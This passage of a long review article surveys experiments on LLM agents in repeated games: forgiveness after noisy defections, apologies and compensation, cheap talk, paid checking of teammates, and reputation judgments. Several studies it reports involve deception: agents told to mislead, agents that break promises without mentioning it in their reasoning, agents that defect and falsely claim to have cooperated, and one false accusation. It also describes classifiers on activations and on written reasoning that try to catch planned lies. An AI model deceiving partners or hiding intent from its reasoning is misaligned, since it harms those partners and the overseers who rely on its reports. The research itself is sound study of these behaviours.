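None of these experiments with newer models included execution errors. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) did, but it had the models write a complete strategy before play instead of choosing each move. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for every style of prompt. GPT-4o translated them all into Python, and the programs played matches of 1,000 rounds. In the matches with errors, each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed.

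The table gives the average points per round when two cooperative strategies from the same model met.

| Prompt | GPT-4o, no noise | GPT-4o, noise | Claude 3.5, no noise | Claude 3.5, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the game | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| The same, then self-criticism and a rewrite | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| A real-world scenario, then the game | 2.82 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.51 |

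The earlier formula for two copies of the same rule gives an average of 2.25 points for two tit-for-tat players at 10 percent noise, and 2.74 for two generous tit-for-tat players that forgive one defection in three. GPT-4o's strategies score between these two averages or match the higher one. Under the first two prompts, Claude's strategies score lower than plain tit-for-tat, even though Claude wrote them to be cooperative and they hardly ever defected on each other without noise.

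Willis and colleagues noticed that Claude's strategies often compared their own running total with the opponent's, while GPT-4o's didn't. This may partly explain how the models responded to a defection. A single accidental defection puts the offender 5 points ahead, and an agent that keeps comparing totals would still see that gap long after the accident.

The third prompt described a situation such as a negotiation over trade protocols, without game-theoretic language, and asked for a high-level approach. The model then learned the rules and adapted its approach to them. This raised Claude's score in noisy play to 2.51. Willis and colleagues suggest that Claude was better at recognizing a possible accident in a realistic setting. But the prompt lowered Claude's score without noise, and in noisy play it made the aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies perform almost alike, so it may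 instead have made the strategies blander.

Self-criticism had little effect on how GPT-4o's cooperative strategies handled accidents, but it made the aggressive ones more effective, mainly because they cooperated more.

The researchers then ran simulations with 12 players, in which successful attitudes spread. Noise generally made aggressive players more likely to take over. When the population began with equal numbers of each attitude, Claude's self-criticized aggressive strategies won 16 percent of runs without noise and 37 percent with it. They would win a third by chance, so noise mostly removed their disadvantage. The researchers attribute this to noise hiding aggression, because when any defection might be an accident, an agent can cheat occasionally without being sure to provoke retaliation.

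If an agent's strategy is a program written in advance, the operator can run it against a simulated crash before deployment to see whether it ever returns to cooperation. The same test can't guarantee how a model that chooses each move afresh will behave, because another sentence in the prompt may change its rule.

### Differences between model families

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, report that forgiveness is something like a stable trait of each developer's models. They ran seven evolutionary tournaments in which language models competed with ten standard strategies and sometimes with one another. The models received the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after each round, and up to 20 past moves. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions and gave a written reason for each.

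Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Google's Gemini models as ruthless because they exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models cooperated a great deal, which put them at a heavy disadvantage in hostile populations. Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving, and tended to restore cooperation after an opponent had exploited it and after it had gained from defecting.

These results partly agree with those of Pal and colleagues, whose Claude model always cooperated after it alone had defected, and whose Gemini model almost never did. But Pal and colleagues also found that Claude never cooperated right after a partner's defection, and that GPT-4o was the least forgiving of their five models. Payne and Alloui-Cros used smaller and older models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and gave them more history. Claude played in only one of their seven tournaments. The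 contrast suggests that forgiveness depends more on the specific model, its prompt and the history it is given than on which company made it.

Llama's behavior also varies by version and prompt. Pal and colleagues review an earlier study by Fontana and others in which Llama 3 behaved much like grim trigger, while Llama 2 kept cooperating with partners that cooperated less than 30 percent of the time. In Pal and colleagues' own tests, Llama 3.3 played generous tit-for-tat at baseline and grim trigger when the prompt mentioned that the game might end.

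The newest models in these five studies, GPT-5 and the two GPT-OSS models, date from August 2025. The results vary so much between versions that they are a poor guide to how a later model will respond to a first defection.

### Known payoffs and real tasks

All these games also give the agent information that B lacks in the opening example. B isn't told that a missing delivery means a loss of exactly 3 points, or that its partner has only two possible actions. The size of the loss affects whether another try is worthwhile, so a deployed agent would have to estimate it before applying any of these rules. None of the five studies tests whether language models estimate it well.

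The games are also familiar to the models, because their payoffs and strategies appear throughout the literature on which the models trained. A payoff table of 3, 0, 5 and 1 is recognizable even when the moves have neutral labels such as L and R. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorized answers had limited use in their tournaments, because the matches ended at random and the opponents included other language models. Willis and colleagues, however, found that both of their models produced standard game-theoretic strategies even when the prompt described a diplomatic negotiation.

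A realistic setting can change a model's behavior even when the payoffs stay the same. In one scenario, Willis and colleagues originally asked for an aggressive strategy toward a fellow academic, with the option of hiding research findings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently refused to write one. The refusals stopped when the researchers moved the same dilemma to commercial engineering.

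## Language models: apologies, compensation and messages

The agents in those games could make amends only through their moves. Deployed agents can usually send each other text as well, so after a missed delivery A could apologize, promise to deliver tomorrow or offer to cover B's loss. B then has to decide whether to believe A.

### Cheap talk

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it doesn't directly reduce the sender's payoff, doesn't bind the sender and can't be verified. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects the common views that such talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and that nobody should ever believe it.

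Whether a message helps depends largely on what the sender would gain by lying. In the stag hunt, each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do too, so a player who has talked the others into cooperating has no reason to defect. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four different models played this game, and allowing one-word messages raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that has talked its partner into cooperating earns 5 by defecting and only 3 by keeping its word, so an opportunist has reason to make the same promises as an honest agent. A promise can still help when the two will meet again, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria, and A can use the message to tell B which one it expects.

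### Apologies after an imposed defection

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models cooperate after apologizing. They told two copies of the same model the outcome of a previous round that neither had actually played, for example that the first agent had defected while the second cooperated. Each agent decided whether to apologize, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list. After seeing what the other had sent, each chose its next move in response to a separate prompt.

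In the standard version, each agent received 2 penalty points for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 0 and its partner 10. The study covers four models, three versions of the penalties and 8,640 two-agent records. In 7,680 of these records, the prompt described an invented earlier round.

The table shows how often each agent cooperated after the first had exploited the second, when apologies were free. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologized in this situation.

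| Model and what the offender did | Offender cooperates | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, apologized | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, apologized | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, apologized | 73% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, didn't apologize | 41% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3, apologized | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini acted in line with their apologies, but their partners often defected anyway. Those partners may still have been willing to forgive, since contrite agents also retaliate once before both sides cooperate again. The experiment stopped after a single move, so it can't show whether the partners were punishing once or had given up on cooperation.

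The partners were also more forgiving than some earlier models that played without messages. In Pal and colleagues' baseline tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never cooperated right after a partner had exploited them. The apologies may explain the difference, but so may the newer models or the different prompts.

An apology can also show who accepts the blame. With an earlier round in the prompt, GPT-5.5 and Gemini were 95 and 97 percentage points more likely to apologize after exploiting a partner than after being exploited, while Mistral was 11 points less likely. Without that earlier round, Mistral apologized every time in both roles, so the recipient could not tell from its apology who was at fault. In all 30 of these trials in which Mistral had been the victim, both agents apologized and then defected.

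The models' stated reasons were no more reliable as predictors of cooperation. Mutual cooperation followed about 74 percent of the time when Claude said it was apologizing for its own defection to repair trust, but about 23 percent of the time when Mistral gave the same reason.

Agents also confused the two actions in some messages. The prompts called defection Option A, but in one trial Claude wrote, "Let's try cooperating with mutual OptionA next round". Both agents then defected. An agent that makes this mistake can keep its word and still harm its partner, so a recipient should check which action a message names instead of relying on its friendly tone.

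### Apologies with compensation

In a second experiment, an agent that apologized could also take over some of its partner's penalty. The table covers the 30 trials per model in which the first agent had exploited the second. The last three columns cover only the trials in which an agent took over some of the penalty.

| Model | Trials with a payment | Average payment | Offender cooperates | Partner cooperates | Both cooperate |
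|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 35.7% | 42.9% | 21.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

In theory, a payment is convincing only if it exceeds what the offender gained by defecting. Under the standard penalties, an offender that pays 5 ends up with a penalty of 5, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation, so it loses by exploiting a partner and then paying. In the harsh version, mutual cooperation also gives each agent a penalty of 5, so an offender that pays 5 ends up as well off as if both had cooperated, and one that pays less comes out ahead. These payments were also less of a sacrifice than they looked, because the adjusted penalties appeared in the next prompt but didn't count towards any later score.

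The evidence for compensation is strongest with Gemini. Its partner cooperated in all 8 trials with a payment, but in only 4 of the 22 where Gemini apologized without paying. If payment and cooperation were unrelated, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. Claude's results point the other way, with mutual cooperation in 3 of 14 trials with a payment and 9 of 16 without one. GPT-5.5 failed to pay only once and Mistral always paid, so neither allows a useful comparison between trials with and without a payment.

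Even Gemini's result is only an association, because Gemini chose when to pay. It may have paid mostly under penalties that made both copies more likely to cooperate, or attached payments to more persuasive messages. The free apologies have a similar problem. After exploiting its partner, Claude apologized about 70 percent of the time if both agents had apologized in the invented earlier round, but only 23 percent of the time if Claude alone had. A friendlier history could therefore have led to both the apology and the cooperation that followed.

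Comparing the two experiments avoids part of this problem, because the researchers decided whether agents could pay at all. GPT-5.5's partners cooperated in at least 29 of 30 trials when payment was possible, compared with 66 percent when it was not. Gemini's cooperated in 12 of 30, slightly down from 46 percent, and Mistral's in 1 of 30, down from 21 percent. The option to pay may have helped GPT-5.5, but there is no sign that it raised cooperation with the other two. The comparison is rough because most of the trials with free apologies also described an earlier round. To measure the effect of compensation, researchers would have to assign payments at random. Ufeoshi and colleagues propose varying the amounts independently in future work.

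Agents could also agree on compensation before anything goes wrong. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, has models propose contracts that transfer points between players depending on how they act, then vote on which to adopt. Such a contract guarantees that A will compensate B for defecting, but B still can't tell why A defected.

### Preventing a quarrel and ending one

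*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) compared ten-round games with and without a short message before each move, using four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Messages raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 58.6 to 82.1 percent. Across four games, agents changed their move from one round to the next 18.9 percent of the time with messages and 63.8 percent without. Much of the drop came from Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, because most of their agents switched moves every round without messages.

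Steadier play doesn't by itself show forgiveness, since an agent that defects forever never switches either. A follow-up test came closer to B's situation. The researchers told an agent in the prompt that it had cooperated last round, and they set its partner's last move and new message. In one message, the partner said it intended to pursue "the mutually beneficial outcome"; in the other, it said it intended to go for its own highest score.

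After a defection, the friendly message made Gemma 2 9B's choices 24 percentage points more changeable than the selfish message did. The difference was 13 points for Granite, 4 for Qwen and under 1 for Falcon 3 7B. The friendly message could have this effect by leading an agent that was otherwise certain to defect to consider cooperating. But the measure counts steady cooperation and steady defection as equally stable, so it can't confirm that the message led to forgiveness.

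Lorè and colleagues also replaced the partner's message with irrelevant sentences such as "The sky is blue". These sentences steadied Falcon's choices about as much as a real message did, and Qwen's choices a little over half as much. Comparing play with and without messages can therefore exaggerate how much a message's content matters.

One conversation before a match seems to increase people's cooperation with a model about as much as repeated conversation does. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2. Chatting once before each match raised the participants' cooperation from 49 to 84 percent, and chatting before every round raised it to 85 percent. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so there was little for further conversation to repair. When a person did defect, GPT-5.2 punished for longer than people do. Talk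 can evidently prevent many first defections, but this experiment provides little evidence about whether it helps after one.

### Messages in a game with accidents

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied a game with accidental moves in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*. Two copies of Gemma-3-12B played 30 rounds with the usual payoffs, and the software reversed each move with 10 percent probability. The prompt included a warning that either player might take an unintended action, but not how often this would happen. In half the games, each agent could send one sentence per round, which its partner read before the next move.

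The researchers gave each agent one of three hidden instructions. Neutral agents had no special motive, benevolent agents cared about their opponent's payoff as much as their own, and deceptive agents were self-interested and free to mislead. After mutual defection, neutral agents returned to cooperation with probability 0.22 with messages, compared with 0.09 without. If two such agents choose independently, it takes an average of about 2.6 rounds for at least one to try cooperating, instead of 5.8.

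That is still slow, and the messages may not fully explain the improvement. Games with messages contained more cooperation, so mutual defection was more likely to follow a period of cooperation, which would itself give an agent a reason to try cooperating again.

In the paper's payoff table, two neutral agents average 2.33 points a round. This is closer to the average for two tit-for-tat players at this error rate (2.25) than to the average for two generous ones (2.74).

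The paper's main example of repair doesn't involve an excuse either. After two rounds of mutual defection, both agents went back to cooperating. One had written that it was playing Defect but hoped both could cooperate from then on. The researchers read this as marking the defections as accidents, but the agent announced its defection and never called it a mistake. The exchange is better evidence that stating a plan helps two agents resume cooperation in the same round, which tit-for-tat players can't arrange.

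Neutral agents broke 1.1 percent of their promises to cooperate, benevolent agents broke none, and deceptive agents broke 84 percent. Deceptive agents promised to cooperate in 89 percent of the rounds in which they defected and 75 percent of those in which they cooperated, so a promise from an agent known to be deceptive is slight evidence that it will defect.

In this game, deceptive agents averaged 1.69 points a round against neutral agents, below the 2.33 that neutral agents averaged with each other. In an evolutionary model based on the recorded payoffs, deceptive agents died out when messages were available. Without messages, a population of deceptive agents could resist the other types in 26 percent of the resampled versions of the model.

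### One partner or a whole group

An agent given the same deceptive instruction scored very well in a public goods game. Four agents shared a supply of apples, and in each round an agent either harvested for itself or cleaned up waste. Waste grew by 8 units a round and each cleaner removed 4, so two of the four had to clean to keep it from building up and destroying the supply. The table shows average points per round when one deceptive agent joined three others.

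| The other three agents | Deceiver, no messages | Deceiver, messages | Each of the others, no messages | Each of the others, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |

The deceiver promised to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which it harvested. The others cleaned in 71 to 78 percent of rounds, compared with 62 or 63 percent without messages.

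Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the contrast to what a victim can do about a lie. In the two-player game, B can stop delivering to A without harming anyone else. A cleaner can't withhold apples from only the deceiver, because every agent loses part of the supply when a cleaner stops. The other agents may therefore prefer to keep cleaning, even after noticing that the deceiver never does.

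Public messages can still help a group in which no agent sets out to deceive. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) tested groups of copies of one model in a game where agents contribute to a common pool. Public messages raised cooperation from 4.5 to 95 percent among Grok agents and from 0 to 55.5 percent among Qwen agents. Private messages alone helped both less, and they lowered cooperation among Gemini agents from 55.5 to 31.5 percent.

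### When a message can separate an accident from intent

Neither Ufeoshi and colleagues nor Tirapongprasert and colleagues compared how partners respond to true and false reports of an accident. Bayes' rule can still show how much such a report should change a partner's belief. In the earlier example with two types of partner, a defection on day one left B with a 53 percent chance that A was an opportunist. Suppose A now writes that its job crashed, as every honest agent would. If opportunists send the same excuse 89 percent of the time, as often as Gemma's deceptive agents sent promises while defecting, the chance falls only to 50 percent.

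The excuse becomes useful when opportunists have trouble producing it. If A attaches a crash report from a platform that both agents trust, and an opportunist could obtain one only 5 percent of the time, the chance that A is an opportunist falls to about 5 percent. Because B can check the report, the message is no longer cheap talk. A large enough payment can also help, though it shows that A wants to continue the arrangement, not that its job crashed.

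B can also judge an agent's promises by whether it kept earlier ones. The promise-breaking rates above describe what Gemma's agents intended to do. With one move in ten reversed, B would see a neutral agent break about 11 percent of its promises and a deceptive one about 77 percent. Each broken promise multiplies the odds that A is deceptive by about seven, and each kept promise divides them by about four. If B initially puts the chance that A is deceptive at 10 percent, one broken promise raises it to 44 percent and a second to 85 percent. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) likewise found that lies about future intentions were less effective when agents could consult each other's past actions. But a more patient opportunist could keep its small promises and break a valuable one, as the eBay fraudsters did.

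These calculations assume that a broken promise is either an accident or a planned lie. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, found a third possibility by having models write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act. In a game where at least one player has to volunteer, only 4.5 percent of GPT-5.2's broken promises were planned. Usually the model announced the action it had planned and then took a different one, which a crash report would not reveal.

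The same model's honesty also varied widely by game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in one game and broke 61.9 percent in another, so a good record on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Models also differed in whether they treated announcements as binding, which led to lasting payoff gaps when different models played together. Ufeoshi and colleagues paired each model only with itself, so their results may not apply when A and B run on different models.

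A's operator has better evidence than B does. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a classifier on Gemma's internal activations, and it perfectly separated deceptive agents' planned lies from promises that the software had reversed. The test included only 25 reversals, and the classifier read the activations just as the model was naming its move, so it may have detected only which move was coming. A classifier trained on the agents' written reasoning did no better than chance. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, also found that most of their nine models usually broke promises without mentioning it in their reasoning. An operator can instead record the move an agent chose before any tool carries it out. If B can see that record and trusts it, B can tell whether A chose to defect or a crash caused the defection, without relying on anything A writes.

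## Language models: checking partners and judging others

B can often check A's work as well as consult a record of A's crash. Between trusting A and cutting it off, B can accept the next delivery and spend resources inspecting it. B may also have to tell other agents what it thinks of A. Researchers have tested language models on both tasks.

### A game with paid checks

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured how far language models trust a teammate by how often they paid to check its work. Four agents must find a four-part password to escape from a room. Each gets one simple arithmetic puzzle, whose answer is one part of the password. For the other three parts, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round an agent can do one of three things:

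- pass;
- pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it;
- volunteer a full password.

A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score, and the rest get nothing.

Three of the agents were copies of the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that determined which games it answered wrongly. The other agents were never told when D failed, so they had to infer it from conflicting answers or a volunteer's death.

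These failures are wrong answers rather than selfish choices, since all four agents need the same password and D gains nothing from a mistake. The experiment therefore tests trust in a partner's competence, and a model might respond differently to a partner that benefits from failing it.

Some models check often whoever their partner is, so Chen compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasoned normally within a game but kept nothing from earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game. The last column covers the ten games after D's failure, when D's answers were right again.

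| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable partner, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 percent. GPT-5.4 mini cut it by 41 percent, although the paper is inconsistent about whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how much it checked.

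After D's one early failure, four of the six models kept checking it more than they checked a perfect partner, but Sonnet did not. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.1 still checked D significantly less than their memoryless versions did, so D's good games after the failure earned it some trust. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked D about as much as its memoryless version did.

The samples were small, with ten runs for each pattern of failures and five for the reliable partner. Chen treats the differences between models as descriptive only.

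### The culprit or the whole team

The models also differed in whom they checked. After the early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 percent of its checks at D's puzzle, compared with 7 percent without memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3 to 28 percent, and the two Claude models stayed at about 25 percent. Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini focus on the agent that failed, while the Claude models recheck the whole team.

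That description fits GPT-5.1 better than Gemini. Multiplying each share by the total number of checks gives a rough count of checks per game on D and on everyone else.

| Model | On D, always right | On D, after one failure | On others, D always right | On others, after D's failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 1.17 | 1.59 |
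| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 1.67 | 1.65 |

GPT-5.1 aimed most of its extra checks at D. Gemini aimed almost two thirds of its extra checks at the other teammates, so D's mistake led it to check the whole team more. Sonnet barely changed its behavior toward anyone.

### Two failures together and apart

In other runs, D failed more than once, at different times. Chen gives full figures for the two Claude models. The table shows the share of their checks aimed at D, counting only games where D was right.

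| Games in which D was wrong | Opus | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 and 5 | 37% | 24% |
| 1 and 2 | 53% | 57% |
| 4 and 5 | 27% | 39% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 59% | 45% |

The models were far more suspicious of D after two failures in a row at the start than after the same number spread apart. They made almost the same total number of checks in both cases, so the timing mainly affected which agents they checked. The result is less clear for two adjacent failures in the middle of a run. Opus then aimed a smaller share of its checks at D than when the failures were spread apart, but that average includes three games before D had failed.

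Chen argues that simple Bayesian updating can't explain this pattern, because the spread schedule has just as many failures and a more recent one. But the averages compare different situations, because all nine of D's correct games come after both failures when it fails in games one and two, while three of the nine come after only one failure when it fails in games one and five. The earlier calculation with two types of partner gives an average suspicion of 48 percent for the first schedule and 32 percent for the second, so a Bayesian agent would show a gap too.

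From game six on, the same calculation gives equal suspicion under both schedules. A difference between the schedules in those games would be better evidence that the models treat a run of failures as a pattern. Chen's charts suggest such a difference for the Claude models, but the paper doesn't give the numbers.

Opus aimed a smaller share of its checks at D when D had a good record before its failures, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a larger share. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39 percent of its checks at D if D had failed in games four and five, and 55 percent if it had failed in games one and two. The corresponding figures were 92 and 82 percent for GPT-5.1, and 43 and 21 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

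### The cost of constant checking

A check in this game can cost much more than a coin. Suppose an agent with four coins thinks D's answer is wrong with probability *p*, trusts the other answers and expects nobody else to volunteer. If it volunteers at once, it can expect 4(1 − *p*) coins. If it checks first, it has three coins left and a one-in-four chance of being eliminated before it can use what it learned, so it can expect 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 coins. Checking is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 44 percent.

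This explains why GPT-5.1, the least suspicious model, had the highest score under every schedule. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest. When D was unreliable, 99 percent of deaths among Flash's agents came from rounds in which nobody volunteered, and 1 percent came from wrong passwords. With a reliable partner, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 coins per agent, almost matching GPT-5.1's 3.80. When D failed in the first two games, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell to 1.92, well below Sonnet's 2.71.

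The ranking depends on the game's penalty for delay. If agents could wait safely and one wrong password killed the whole team, heavy checking would probably be worthwhile. An operator choosing a model for this kind of work therefore needs to know how much harm a missed error and a late answer would each do.

### How models rate others

When B checks A's work, only B learns the result. When B publishes a rating, it also affects how strangers treat A.

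Pires and colleagues studied how 21 language models give such ratings. They used 43,200 prompts, each describing one person helping another or refusing to, and asked the models to label the potential helper "good" or "bad". Each prompt also included the model's earlier opinion of the recipient. The researchers varied the wording, the names and the kind of help. The table shows how often six of the models labeled the potential helper "good" after each act.

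| Model | Helps good | Refuses good | Helps bad | Refuses bad | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0.4% | 95.6% | 13.5% | Image scoring |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 19.7% | 99.7% | 68.5% | Simple standing |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2.2% | 26.5% | 82.6% | Stern judging |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96.1% | 0% | 46.1% | 0.7% | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72.3% | 50.6% | None |
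| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 83.5% | Approves almost everything |

The models largely agreed on how to judge behavior toward good recipients. All except Llama 2 7B approved at least 85 percent of those who helped a good recipient and at most 25 percent of those who refused. If A's job crashed while A was serving a good partner, almost any of these models would probably label A bad, although none of the prompts presented a refusal as an accident.

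Across models, approval for helping a bad recipient ranged from 27 to 100 percent, and approval for refusing one ranged from 1 to 84 percent. The approval rate for refusing shows how far each model accepts justified punishment.

Pires and colleagues fed these ratings into the simulation described earlier, in which stern judging produced the most cooperation with public reputations and shunning the least. Most of the models' ratings fell between image scoring and simple standing and led to cooperation in roughly 50 to 75 percent of interactions. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

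When each agent keeps its own private list of reputations, this ranking reverses, and Llama 3.3 70B's ratings do worse than Claude 3.5 Haiku's. In most model families, newer and larger versions had moved from image scoring toward simple standing, which helps if agents share one list but hurts if they don't.

GPT-4o's ratings depart only slightly from the simple standing rule, but they led to little cooperation because the model approved one in five refusals to help a good recipient. Defectors could therefore sometimes keep a good label.

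### Instructions and context can change a rating

Language models can judge the same act differently in different settings. Across all the models, approval for refusing a bad recipient was almost 40 percent lower when the prompt named a concrete need and spelled out the costs and benefits than when it did neither. Names that suggested a different gender or region shifted average approval by up to nearly 10 percent. An agent trying to repair its reputation therefore can't be sure which acts a model will approve of.

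Pires and colleagues tried to steer four of the models with an extra sentence. When the stated goal was to maximize cooperation, all four moved toward image scoring, which isn't the best rule for that goal when reputations are public. The models seem to have simply rewarded cooperative acts.

Another sentence prompted the models to consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone used their reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B's approval for helping a good recipient then fell from 85 to 2 percent. It approved almost nothing else either, so an agent with a bad label would have had almost no way to clear it.

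Without such instructions, models nearly always gave a good label to someone who did a single good act toward a good recipient. The prompts included no record for the person being judged, so the results don't show whether a model would hold an earlier defection against someone who has since helped.

### Ratings in a group of three

Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in the three-player public goods game described earlier. The prompts included the judged player's own reputation. The researchers labeled the two actions X and Y so the models couldn't rely on the words "cooperate" and "defect", and repeated each question 50 times.

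Given only the basic facts, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation, much as image scoring does. The researchers then added background in two ways. In one version, they summarized the principles behind the leading eight, including approval of a good agent that withholds help from a bad one. In the other, they gave the goal of sustaining cooperation and deterring free riders, and stated that withholding can sometimes be acceptable.

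Both additions made the models more willing to approve of withholding, but mostly when both of the player's partners were bad. When exactly one was bad, which is when the most robust rules call for withholding, the models approved of it in only a minority of cases. Wei and colleagues call the models "overly forgiving" and warn that they may not reliably prevent exploitation.

The models' reluctance is understandable because withholding from the group also hurts the partner who did nothing wrong, and the two-player principles in the prompt don't cover that case. A model could understand justified punishment between two agents and still reject it in a group.

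### Unforgiving players and forgiving judges

When the same two models were players in Pal and colleagues' baseline tests, neither ever cooperated right after a partner defected.

Models may respond differently as players and as judges because the two roles come with different stakes and instructions. A player has just lost points, may lose more, and is told to collect as many as it can. A judge loses nothing and is asked whether an act is acceptable. Refusing to contribute looks bad by itself, and it looks justified only if the judge considers what would happen if nobody ever refused. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two studies used different games and prompts.

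The mismatch could do real damage if B and the judge run on the same model. If that model retaliates as a player but rates by image scoring, B will refuse to work with a defector and the judge will give B a bad label for refusing.

How a model plays does not reliably predict how it will judge others. Llama 3.3 70B was the only one of the five models in Pal and colleagues' study that sometimes cooperated right after a partner defected. But as a judge, it was the least willing of the 21 models in Pires and colleagues' study to approve of helping a bad recipient.

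### Gossip among agents

Agents can also spread reputations without a central judge. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with eight language models playing a donation game. Nine agents met in random pairs for 36 rounds, though the prompt described the game as endless. No pair met twice. A donor who helped lost 1 point, and the recipient gained 5. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The other agents could read the message but hadn't seen the donor's choice.

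Without messages, six of the eight models never helped. The other two, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, helped 36 percent and 8 percent of the time. With messages, all eight helped at least 60 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode always helped. Messages meant that helping a stranger benefited the helper, because future donors would read about it.

Some messages were false. In one example, a donor helped Qwen3-235B, which then accused the donor of defecting. Zhu and colleagues also tested deliberate lying by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the two liars, because they could compare the gossip with their own experience.

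Letting donors publish their own account of what they did was riskier, and cooperation fell in six of the eight models. It dropped from 94 to 15 percent with Llama 4 Maverick and from 69 percent to zero with Qwen3-235B. Agents using these models often defected and then claimed to have cooperated. Each average comes from only five runs, and some varied widely, but the largest drops are hard to attribute to chance. An honest agent needs a way to explain an accidental defection, but allowing explanations can also tempt agents to defect and lie about it.

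Zhu and colleagues also replaced the written messages with a 0 or a 1. When the agents had no agreed meaning for the two signals, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98 to 20 percent. When they had an agreed meaning, its cooperation was 99 percent, and three other models always cooperated. The remaining four cooperated less than they had with written gossip, which the researchers take as evidence that words carry useful context. However, Qwen3-235B's drop from 69 to 36 percent is small relative to the variation between runs.

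### Can an agent live down bad gossip?

The experiments show that gossip can lead agents to exclude a defector, but not whether it leads them to take back a reformed one. Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and never posted messages. As reports about it accumulated, the others helped it less, and their messages about it were mostly negative. Because it never reformed, they had no reason to take it back.

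The design also left little time for recovery. In 36 rounds, each agent acted as donor only four times, and every message stayed on the public log. An agent that defected on its first turn could earn at most three favorable reports to counter the bad one.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that gossip can sustain cooperation if agents value the future enough. The strategy in their proof is a form of grim trigger, under which agents permanently stop helping anyone reported to have defected even once. The proof doesn't establish that permanent exclusion is necessary, and rules such as simple standing can sustain cooperation without it.

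In its false accusation, Qwen3-235B advised others to withhold help from the donor "until he demonstrates a willingness to reciprocate". Later partners who read a message like this can learn when to stop punishing, which they can't learn from a permanent bad mark. A test of recovery would have to include an agent that defects, reforms and then meets partners who have read such a message.

Recovery is easier in this game than in many real markets, because an agent with a bad record still gets its turn as donor and can earn a good report, while a seller that everyone avoids has no chance to earn one. Paid checks could help such a seller, since a buyer could place a small order, inspect the work and publish the result without first trusting the seller.

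## Training experiments

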